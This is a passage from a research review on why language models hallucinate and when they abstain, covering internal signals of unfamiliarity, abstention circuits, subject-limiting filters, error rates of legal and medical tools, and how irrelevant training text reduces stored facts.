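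Other researchers have looked for the signal inside the network. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the vector, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network) processes the result and adds its own output. A hidden state is the vector at a given layer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the hidden state, such as whether a statement is true. According to *Structured but Silent* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell observed in 2023 that hidden states track the truth of a statement even when the model confidently outputs a falsehood. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

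An internal sign that the model does not know would be most useful when the output gives no warning. A consistency check catches a model that gives a different birthday each time, but it fails in the case *DECK* (2026) describes, where the model repeats the same invention on every attempt and gives each token a high probability. A second model acting as judge may not help either, since it often has the same gap in its knowledge. *DECK* suggests reading hidden states in these cases, because a probe of Llama-3-8B picked up part of the missing signal.

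### Familiar and unfamiliar names

To decline to answer a question about an invented basketball player, a model has to detect that the name is unfamiliar. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for an internal signal of unfamiliarity in two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models about players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

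They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction is a fixed vector, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. To find directions that detect known entities, they computed

separation score = share of known entities on which the direction is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

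and used the reverse for unknown entities. The best directions lay in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

A direction might accompany unfamiliar names without affecting the answer, so the researchers intervened. In a method called steering, they added a multiple of a direction to the hidden state:

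new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction

Researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the "unknown" direction, the model declined to answer nearly all of them. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often. In one example, this addition made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

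The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also large, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Still, the directions clearly influence both abstention and recall. The attention heads that retrieve facts about a name attend more to known names, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for those names.

A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it, so Ferrando and colleagues also searched for directions that predict errors on questions a chat model does attempt. In the older Gemma 2B, the best direction was active on text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen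 wrong answer has a higher signal than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. At 0.73, the signal would rank about one pair in four the wrong way round, so a model that relied on it would still make many errors.

### When a familiar name switches off the warning

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has a similar mechanism, which makes it decline by default. Anthropic researchers traced the first word of its replies back to internal features, which resemble the directions in Gemma. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user talks to the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. If the model recognises a name, "known answer" features suppress both groups and it answers. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it replies "Basketball", but when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar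 name, it replies that it can't find a record of him.

This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the features that would have led the model to decline. The model did decline when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

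The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features. When they weakened the "known answer" features in the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and the model eventually declined to answer. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model hallucinate in the Batson question and name an apparently random sport for Michael Batkin. But the features account for only part of the mechanism, since activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal levels.

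A misfire of this kind could help explain invented references, which the singleton rate does not explain. A famous researcher's name occurs so often in the training data that a model can recognise it without having stored the titles of their papers. The Karpathy case is a single example, so it does not show how many invented references arise this way.

### A score for answering or abstaining

Many questions that call for abstention contain no unfamiliar name. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision more generally, at the moment before a model writes its first token. At that point the model has a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. They defined the commit-abstain margin as

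Δ = highest logit of any token that begins an answer − highest logit of any token that begins an abstention

A positive margin favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. The abstention set has 17 tokens, including "Unfortunately", "Insufficient" and "Cannot", and every other token counts as beginning an answer. This division is crude, but the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the full reply answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

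The researchers measured the margin in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table averages the published results for the ten models.

| Benchmark | Why a question is unanswerable | AUROC | Unanswerable, but margin favours answering | Answerable, but margin favours abstaining |
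|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | nobody knows the answer, as with future events | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | the supplied passage does not contain the answer | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | one of the necessary documents is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| All three | | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

Here the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. The mean of 0.811 shows that the models' scores contain information about whether a question can be answered. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

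However, the models leaned towards abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions (last column), so they had no overall bias towards answering on these tests. Some of those abstentions may have been right, because a model may not know the answer to an answerable question.

Some of the 27% are not clear hallucinations either. One SQuAD 2.0 passage reports that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats in a Scottish election. The question was "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?", and Ministral 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. This counts as an error because only an abstention is scored as correct, but the reply corrects the question's false premise without making anything up.

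### Early signals to answer, late signals to abstain

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that determine the margin. They gave selected attention heads and MLPs a gate, which multiplies a component's output by a number between 0 and 1. Keeping the model's own parameters fixed, they trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. From that starting point, they continued the training in two ways:

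- In one run, they added pressure to open every gate. If a component's gate stayed closed, they labelled the component "abstention-promoting".
- In the other, they added pressure to close every gate. If a component's gate stayed open, they labelled the component "commitment-promoting".

Components that gave way to the pressure both times were irrelevant. The rest, a median of 5.2% of all components, make up what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit.

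In every model, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones in the earlier layers. Two models had no abstention-promoting components in the first 60% of their layers, and in the other eight the ratio averaged 2.7 to 1. By the final layers the numbers were nearly equal. On unanswerable questions, the running total of the margin rose through the first 80% of the layers whether the model ended up answering or abstaining. It then fell sharply when the model abstained, but kept rising until about 90% of the way through when the model answered. The researchers conclude that support for answering accumulates first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

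To test the components' roles, they multiplied their outputs. Tripling the commitment-promoting ones cut wrong abstentions from 32% to 21% of answerable questions and raised wrong attempts from 30% to 42% of unanswerable ones. Tripling the abstention-promoting ones had the opposite effect: wrong attempts fell from 30% to 20%, and wrong abstentions rose from 32% to 42%. (The starting rates differ slightly from those in the table because these tests used only held-out questions.)

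At a multiplier of 1,000, the two kinds of component no longer had symmetrical effects. Commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated wrong abstentions, while abstention-promoting ones still left wrong attempts at about 26%. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the signals to answer are intrinsically stronger. But the difference may have a simpler cause, because such a large multiplier outweighs everything else in the hidden state, and the margin compares 17 abstention tokens with the whole remaining vocabulary. A badly disrupted model will probably favour some token that counts as answering, whatever the amplified component normally does. The results at three times the normal strength are better evidence of how the model normally works.

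The labels can also mislead, because they depend on whether a component raises the margin more on answerable or unanswerable questions. The paper's appendix describes a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as "abstention-promoting" even though it pushes towards answering in both cases. Similarly, a component may count as "commitment-promoting" because it lowers the margin on unanswerable questions.

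This helps explain why removing the commitment-promoting components flipped 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. If these components simply pushed the model to answer, removing them should have had the opposite effect. Their removal also lowered the AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen components, so they evidently help the model tell the two kinds of question apart. The account of an early push and a late correction is therefore too simple, although the running totals support the timing.

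### Acting on the signal

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to abstain, using each component's contribution to the margin. It made the right decision on 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin alone. So a model's components contain information that its own decision does not reflect. But most of the improvement came from answering questions that the models had wrongly declined. Wrong abstentions fell from 32% to 13%, while the published figures imply that wrong attempts fell only from about 30% to 25%.

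Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models may express uncertainty in their reasoning and still answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call whose rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The problem doesn't state the initial rate, and a model typically notes this within a few sentences of its reasoning. *AbstentionOPSD* reports that training on one unlabelled example is enough to make a model act on an omission it has noted. A single arithmetic problem could hardly teach a model to recognise missing information in general, so the model probably had that ability already.

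These results concern questions that have no answer or lack an essential piece of information. Such questions are easier to flag than a complete question whose answer the model happens not to know, such as one about a stranger's birthday. Nguyen and colleagues state that their work does not address wrong answers to answerable questions. The best evidence above on those errors is Ferrando and colleagues' weaker signal, which has an AUROC of 0.73.

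Some errors do not come from missing knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists that require a choice between two candidates, with separate follow-up questions about the fact that rules out the wrong candidate and the fact that fits the right one. One Claude configuration answered both follow-up questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong candidate on 19% of those items. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors. A signal for missing facts would not have caught them, because the model had the facts but failed to use them.

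### Did training cause the pattern?

An early push towards answering looks like the answer bias that post-training can instil, but the commit-abstain study cannot show where the push came from, because all ten models had already been through post-training. To identify the cause, researchers would have to measure the same margin, layer by layer, in copies of one model saved before and after each training stage.

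In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a related signal, the direction in a model's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. They computed it by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, and found that it was nearly the same in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On statements about which country a city is in, a probe trained on the base Llama model classified the post-trained model's hidden states with 96% accuracy, slightly better than a probe trained on the post-trained model itself.

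Post-training therefore left the internal sign of truth intact but changed the direction linked to refusal. However, Du and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests, which may not share a mechanism with "I don't know". They also used ready-made statements, so the result about truth may not hold for answers that a model generates itself.

Post-training may largely strengthen mechanisms that the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined why Llama 3.1 8B agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. Of the ten most influential attention heads in the early group, seven were the same in the base and instruction-tuned models, but the top ten had more than twice the effect after tuning. Ferrando and colleagues' result also fits this explanation, because the directions they found with autoencoders trained on the base model also controlled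 abstention in the chat model.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison for abstention itself. The study gave three commercial models true-or-false logic problems, then added "Unknown" as a third option. Although every problem had a definite answer, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

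When the researchers removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these problems and abstained because of the prompt. But guessing would get 50% right. If the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, 66% accuracy means they knew only about a third of the answers, so much of the abstention may have been justified.

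They also compared three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B: the base model, a copy after supervised fine-tuning, and a copy trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. Offering "Unknown" as an extra option raised its probability in the later layers. The effect was largest after supervised fine-tuning, smaller in the base model, and smallest after reinforcement learning. The test covers only abstaining when the prompt offers that option, which is easier than saying "I don't know" unprompted.

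These findings suggest that the early push towards answering in the commit-abstain pattern may be left over from pretraining, which rewards plausible continuations, and that post-training may have added a late correction that is too weak. Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this description. When the researchers gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball", and it declined only in its role as an assistant. If this reading is right, base models should already have the early push, and post-training should mainly change the later layers. If post-training created the bias towards answering, the early push should be stronger in the finished model than in the base model. Until someone compares the two, the evidence that post-training can cause guessing has to come from experiments that change the training itself.

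## Does the lack of a defined subject area cause wrong answers, and does defining one help?

Internal signals of ignorance concern what a model can answer, which is a separate matter from what its developer wants it to answer. Suppose a bank uses a general model to answer customers' questions about mortgages:

| | The model knows the answer | The model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| About mortgages | What is a fixed rate? | What was the early repayment fee on a loan the bank withdrew in 2009? |
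| About something else | What is the capital of France? | When is my neighbour's birthday? |

A knowledge boundary separates the columns, and a domain boundary separates the rows. Hallucinations come mostly from the right-hand column, where the model doesn't know the answer. Limiting the assistant to mortgages would stop it from inventing a birthday, but it would also stop it from naming Paris, and the assistant could still invent a repayment fee.

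Pretraining doesn't give a model a domain boundary, because the training text doesn't label any subject as out of bounds. Developers of general assistants have little reason to add a boundary later, since they want the assistants to answer questions on almost any subject.

Older recognition programs often had a reject option, which let them decline to answer. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper gave the standard rule for using it. Suppose a program reads handwritten digits, and the penalty is 1 for misreading a digit and c for passing it to a clerk. The program should pass the digit on whenever the probability that its best guess is right is below 1 − c. If c is 0.1, it answers only when that probability is at least 90%.

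Chow's rule uses the same arithmetic as a penalty for wrong answers in an exam. It catches doubtful digits but can miss inputs that aren't digits. The program divides its probability among the ten digits, so if someone writes the letter S, it may report a 5 with 99% confidence. Catching letters requires a domain boundary, which here is a separate test of whether the input is a digit at all.

Several of the models described above decline questions about unfamiliar names far more often than questions about familiar ones. So a model without a domain boundary does not necessarily handle questions outside its competence in the same way as those inside it. But the lack of a boundary may still allow many errors that a boundary would prevent. If so, imposing one should reduce wrong answers outside the domain without increasing them inside it.

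The first half of that prediction will almost certainly come true, because a filter that blocks every question about geography removes every error about geography, whatever caused the errors. A drop in errors would therefore show that a boundary helps, but not that the lack of one caused the errors. The evidence is indirect, because none of the studies below counts wrong answers both inside and outside a subject boundary, with and without the boundary in place.

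### An instruction and a gate

The cheapest boundary is a sentence in the prompt. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared such a sentence with a gate, a separate program that can block an answer before the user sees it. The instruction told the model to abstain when it had too little evidence. The gate computed a "support deficit":

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

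A is the share of three sampled answers that agree. P is the overlap in wording between the answer to the original question and the answer to a rephrased version. C is the share of the answer's words that appear in the text supplied with the question. The gate blocked any answer with S above 0.55.

The main test had 50 questions, each with a short text or an empty space where a text should be. For ten questions, the text contained the answer. For the other 40, the model was supposed to abstain because the answer was missing, two sources contradicted each other, or the prompt demanded a confident answer that no text supported. The table gives the hallucination rate as a share of all 50 questions.

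| Model | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

The instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each decline one of the ten questions they could have answered. The gate blocked none of those ten, but it let through seven of the ten answers that the two models gave when the sources conflicted. The models had picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, using words from the text, so the answers scored well on all three measures.

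The table gives little support for Hintsanen's conclusion that near-zero hallucination required both methods. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for two models and removed one error in 50 for the third. The combination also needs about 22 model calls per question.

The gate looked more useful in a second test, but that test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. It used 100 questions from the benchmark TruthfulQA, with no supporting text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 of them when told to abstain, while the gate blocked 98 to 100 answers from every model. The gate probably blocks many correct answers too, because it is very strict when there is no text. C is then always 0, so an answer passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. Even three identical answers would need a 35% overlap in wording with the answer to the rephrased question.

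Both methods set the boundary by the supplied evidence rather than by subject. This makes the task easier, because a model can check whether a page contains an answer more easily than whether its own memory does. Hintsanen's three models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different today.

### A mathematical limit on off-topic answers

Users can often get a model to ignore its instructions. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a health chatbot that declines to help with tax fraud, then agrees when the user adds a string of odd characters to the same request. The paper's method, VALID, limits the probability of any given off-topic response, whatever the user types.

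It uses two models. L is an ordinary language model that answers the user's prompt x. G, the guide, is a small model trained from scratch only on text from the domain, and it never sees the prompt. When L proposes a response y with N tokens, the system shows it to the user only if

log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ k × N

where k is a threshold set by the developer. A high ratio means that the response is much more probable under the general model than under the domain model, which suggests that it is off-topic. If the response fails the test, L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines. The probability that the whole system, M, produces y is therefore limited:

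M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

On each try, L produces y with probability L(y | x), and the system accepts y only if that probability is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Over T tries, the probability that the system returns y is therefore at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This limit does not depend on x, so it holds for every prompt, including adversarial ones.

For example, let k be 2 and T be 1, and take two ten-token responses, one about medicine and one about geography. Suppose L gives every token in both a probability of 0.1, so each response has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If G gives each medical token a probability of 0.05, the limit on the medical response is about 10⁻⁷, which is above 10⁻¹⁰ and so does not restrict it. If G gives each geographical token a probability of only 0.01, the limit on the geographical response is about 10⁻¹⁴, which is below 10⁻¹⁰, so the system rejects it.

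Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, using Llama-3-8B as L and a guide less than a fortieth of its size. They trained the guide on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The off-topic examples came from SQuAD, a general reading test, with the medical subjects removed. At the threshold that best separated the two sets, the system rejected 99% of off-topic responses and 1% of medical ones.

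Stronger guarantees against off-topic responses reduced the number of correct answers. Llama answered 73.4% of the questions in a medical benchmark, PubMedQA, correctly. When the researchers required that no off-topic response in their sample could have a probability above 10⁻⁵, the score fell to 66.7%, because the system rejected about 9% of the correct answers. At 10⁻¹⁰, it rejected about 35% of them, and the score fell to 47.7%.

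The guarantee also limits the probability of each off-topic response only separately. There are so many possible off-topic responses that their combined probability could still be considerable. Emde and colleagues say they could not compute the total and could check the limit only on a finite sample.

More importantly for hallucination, the method tests whether a response resembles text from the domain, not whether it is true. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that may properly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. The guide does not take the question as input, so the system might accept the same reply to "How often should I shower?" They also expect a guide to usually fail to distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. A false statement about medicine would then pass as easily as a true one. The experiment did not measure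 this because it ran only correct answers through the filter.

### Models built for one task

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, defines a model's subject area by choosing its training data. Its "focused language models" are small models for banks, trained from scratch on text selected for a single task. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that they have fewer than 10 billion parameters and handle jobs such as checking loan documents and monitoring conversations with customers. Scott Zoldi, FICO's chief analytics officer, told the site that a niche model would have only the information it needs, so it could not draw on anything that might introduce hallucinations.

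Experts at the bank first write examples of good and bad replies, for instance to customers in financial hardship. FICO expands a few hundred of these into millions of synthetic examples and trains the model on them. The experts also write "knowledge anchors", which are questions the model should handle, paired with approved answers. There may be a hundred of them or more than a thousand.

A second model then gives every response a trust score from 1 to 999. According to FICO, this model removes words from outside the domain from both the question and the response, converts what remains of each into a vector, and measures how close that vector is to those of the anchors. The bank chooses the minimum score it requires, so the trust score acts as a reject option that includes a test of whether the question and response fit the domain.

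FICO writes that such models "outperform the largest language models in the world". Zoldi (2026) calls them a "hallucination-free" foundation for automated decisions. Both are a vendor's claims about its own product, and neither the company's announcement nor Zoldi's article supports them with an error rate, a comparison with another model, or a test of how well the trust score separates right answers from wrong ones. Zoldi does cite a hallucination rate of up to 79% in a test of other companies' reasoning models, but that rate does not measure how often FICO's models are wrong.

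The approach makes some sense because a bank's hardship policy contains few facts, and millions of examples can repeat each of them many times. The singleton rate would then be low, and so would the minimum error rate it implies. A domain with a few hundred questions is also small enough for experts to check most of the answers before customers see them.

But selecting the data does not by itself prevent falsehoods. Some of the small models that Miao and Kearns trained only on genuine film records still produced false ones about half the time. The trust score therefore has to catch many of the false answers, but an answer can be close to an approved one and still be wrong. If the policy allows a three-month payment holiday and the model offers six months, the two sentences differ by one word. FICO says its trust model can quantify subtle differences, and a test on near misses like this would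 show whether it can.

Emde and colleagues offer a little evidence on models trained only on domain text, because their guide model was trained that way. They report that it did much worse on the medical task than the general model. But it had only 184 million parameters, and they had built it to recognise medical text rather than to answer questions.

### Specialised and general models on medical questions

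Independent researchers have more often tested another kind of specialised model, made by training a general model further on text from one field. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compared four medical models with seven general ones on seven tasks. These included identifying nonsense questions, identifying when none of the offered answers was correct, and recalling the title or web address of a medical paper.

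The median general model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model 51.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored 87.6%, and more than 97% when prompted to reason step by step. MedGemma, Google's medical model, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

These figures do not isolate the effect of specialisation, because differences in model size and age could explain much of the gap. The medical models included PMC-LLaMA and two 13-billion-parameter models, all based on Meta's Llama models, and were compared with some of the strongest commercial systems of the time.

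*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between general and medical models of equal size answering questions about medical images. It compared LLaVA-1.5 with the medical LLaVA-Med, both with 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL with the medical MedGemma, both with 4 billion. The general model did better in both pairs and on every type of image. The paper suggests that medical fine-tuning may add knowledge while making a model less robust to questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Two pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the models in a pair may differ in more than their medical training. But the result fits the evidence that fine-tuning on new facts can damage what a model has already learned.

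These results count against the idea that a specialist model hallucinates less within its own field. They are weaker evidence about domain boundaries, because medical fine-tuning does not create one. A model with extra medical training may still answer a question about tax law, and neither study tested whether it does.

### When the error is inside the subject

The most serious objection to subject limits is that many errors concern the subject the system is meant to cover. Legal research tools are a clear example, because they answer only legal questions and draw on databases of real law. Before answering, such a tool searches its database and gives the language model the documents it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. One vendor, Casetext, promised in 2023 that its product would not make up facts because it would answer from reliable sources or not answer at all.

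Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three tools from the two largest legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that they could not choose questions according to the results. About three-quarters were lawyers' everyday research questions or questions about particular courts or recent changes in the law. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

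The last column and the hallucination figure for Ask Practical Law AI are calculated from the published shares. Incomplete answers include refusals and answers without proper citations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

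Every question was about law, so a rule against off-topic questions would not have prevented any of these errors. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents, which suggests the documents helped. But the comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because the prompt told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. Even so, when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

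A domain narrower than "law" did not prevent wrong answers from Ask Practical Law AI, which drew only on articles by the publisher's own lawyers and not on cases or statutes. Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete answers to this restriction. The restriction reduced the number of hallucinations by reducing the number of complete answers, but nearly half of those were still wrong.

The errors show why. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. It also gave the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided in one fraud case. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, it relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

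Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinated answers by contributing cause, and an answer could have several. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of those from Westlaw's tool, 49% from Ask Practical Law AI and 28% from Lexis+ AI, whose most common cause was failing to find the best sources (47%). Citing law that did not apply, for example because a later court had overruled it, contributed to 23–38%. In the medical study, physicians similarly attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge.

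A filter that checks only the subject cannot detect such mistakes, and even a strong language model may miss them. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), leading models accepted citations 40–63% of the time when the cited authority discussed the right legal topic but made a different point.

The legal tools have changed since 2024, so the percentages in the table no longer describe current products, but errors still occur. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), which warns about the age of the study, also reports that a US appeals court found errors in April 2026 in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a federal court dealt in October 2026 with filings whose author had copied propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Such cases don't establish how often errors occur.

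A newer test suggests that specialised tools have lost much of any lead they had in accuracy. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 research questions without being told which product had written them. Three legal tools scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The legal tools scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources, probably because they had better databases. The largest publishers are missing from the results, as the trade news site Legal IT Insider pointed out, and Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication. The published scores may therefore overstate how well legal tools perform as a group.

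### How many errors could a boundary remove?

The answer depends mainly on how many off-topic questions people ask. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions. It gets 80% of on-topic questions right and 15% wrong, gets 40% of off-topic questions right and 50% wrong, and abstains on the rest. A filter as accurate as the best one in the medical experiment by Emde and colleagues would block 99% of off-topic responses and 1% of on-topic ones. Assume that within each group it blocks right and wrong answers at the same rate.

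| Off-topic questions | Wrong answers without the filter | Wrong answers with it | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 157 | 146 | 16 |
| 100 | 185 | 134 | 47 |
| 500 | 325 | 77 | 202 |

With 20 off-topic questions, the filter removes 7% of the errors and blocks more right answers than wrong ones. With 500, it removes 76% of the errors. Many of the blocked right answers are to off-topic questions, which a bank may be happy to leave to others, but in the first row half are to questions the assistant was meant to answer. In all three rows, nearly all the remaining errors are on the assistant's own subject.

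A stricter filter does not fix this. At the setting that guaranteed a limit of 10⁻⁵, the medical system rejected 15% of on-topic responses. Rejecting the same share in the second row would leave about 115 wrong answers on the assistant's own subject instead of 134, but it would also remove 108 right ones. Filtering by the model's estimated chance of being right is a better way to remove these errors, because it can keep the answer about the fixed rate and withhold the one about the old repayment fee.

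The domain can also be so narrow that it includes only questions with approved answers. The assistant then makes few errors, but it can handle only a few questions. FICO's knowledge anchors partly take this approach, and the tradeoff may be worthwhile for a bank's hardship policy.

The first column of the table is close to zero for a general assistant, because almost no subject is off-topic. The questions about the meaning of "PGGB" and Adam Kalai's birthday were both within ChatGPT's intended scope. No subject limit could have stopped its answers to them and still left it a general assistant, so the lack of a limit can't be a main cause of those answers.

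## Does irrelevant text in a corpus weaken what a model learns?

A developer who wants a legal assistant can train a model mainly on legal text instead of filtering its answers by subject. But a corpus of court judgments contains a lot of text that isn't about law. Each page may include the case name and a page number, and each file may end with the database owner's copyright notice. Some judgments may be scans of old paper copies, in which software has misread "modern" as "modem". The judgments also discuss whatever the parties disagreed about, so a negligence case may quote a surgeon on blood clots and a patent case may explain how to make a dye.

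All of this is incidental data, although whether a passage is incidental depends on what the model is for. The surgeon's testimony has little relevance to checking filing deadlines, but it is very important for assessing injury claims.

Web corpora contain gibberish, which Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trace to decoding errors, websites' defences against automated copying, and unmaintained sites. Other web text makes sense but is useless to a model, such as the serial number of a random product, an example from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). Such text can take up most of a corpus. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, report that over 95% of the pretraining tokens of OLMo 2, an open model, come from general web data and less than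 0.1% from Wikipedia.

Incidental text might lead to wrong answers in two ways besides containing errors that a model copies. It could use up training time and storage, so that the model learns fewer of the facts that matter. Passing mentions could also teach the model just enough about an outside subject to make a question look familiar, but too little to answer it. Researchers have measured the loss of facts in small models, but the argument about passing mentions is an inference from other findings.

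### Junk that resembles useful facts

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They invented people, gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer, and turned these facts into short biographies. Because the facts are random, a model that states one correctly must have stored it. They counted the stored knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and a whole biography about 48.

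Models built like GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Irrelevant text can therefore reduce how much a model stores. If seven-eighths of a training run of fixed length is junk, each useful fact appears only an eighth as often.

To test whether junk does further harm, Allen-Zhu and Li kept the number of times each useful fact appeared the same and made training eight times as long. One-eighth of the text was useful biographies. The rest was biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so few people appeared more than once or twice. The table shows how much useful knowledge the models stored for their size, relative to the amount stored by a model that saw each useful fact 100 times and no junk.

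| Other seven-eighths of the text | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | as little as 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | 33% |
| 100 million people | 600 | 67% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 77% |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million people, useful text labelled | 100 | 50% |
| 100 million people, useful text labelled | 300 | 100% |

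In the first row, the model saw the useful facts as often as the comparison model did, so dilution can't explain why it stored as little as one-twentieth as much. Longer training recovered most of the loss, but the run with 1,000 appearances took 80 times as long as the run without junk.

Constantly repeated junk did no damage. If the same holds for real corpora, page headers and copyright notices should be fairly harmless, because a model can learn them once and then predict them easily. Case numbers, invoice amounts and witnesses' addresses are closer to the harmful kind of junk, since nearly every one is new.

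The experiment is an extreme case, though. The junk had the same format as the useful text, consisted entirely of random facts such as people's birthdays, and made up seven-eighths of the corpus. Few real corpora contain so much text of this kind. The 5% figure shows that irrelevant text can do great harm, but a developer can't use it to predict the harm from a typical web crawl.

### When ordinary web text crowds out facts

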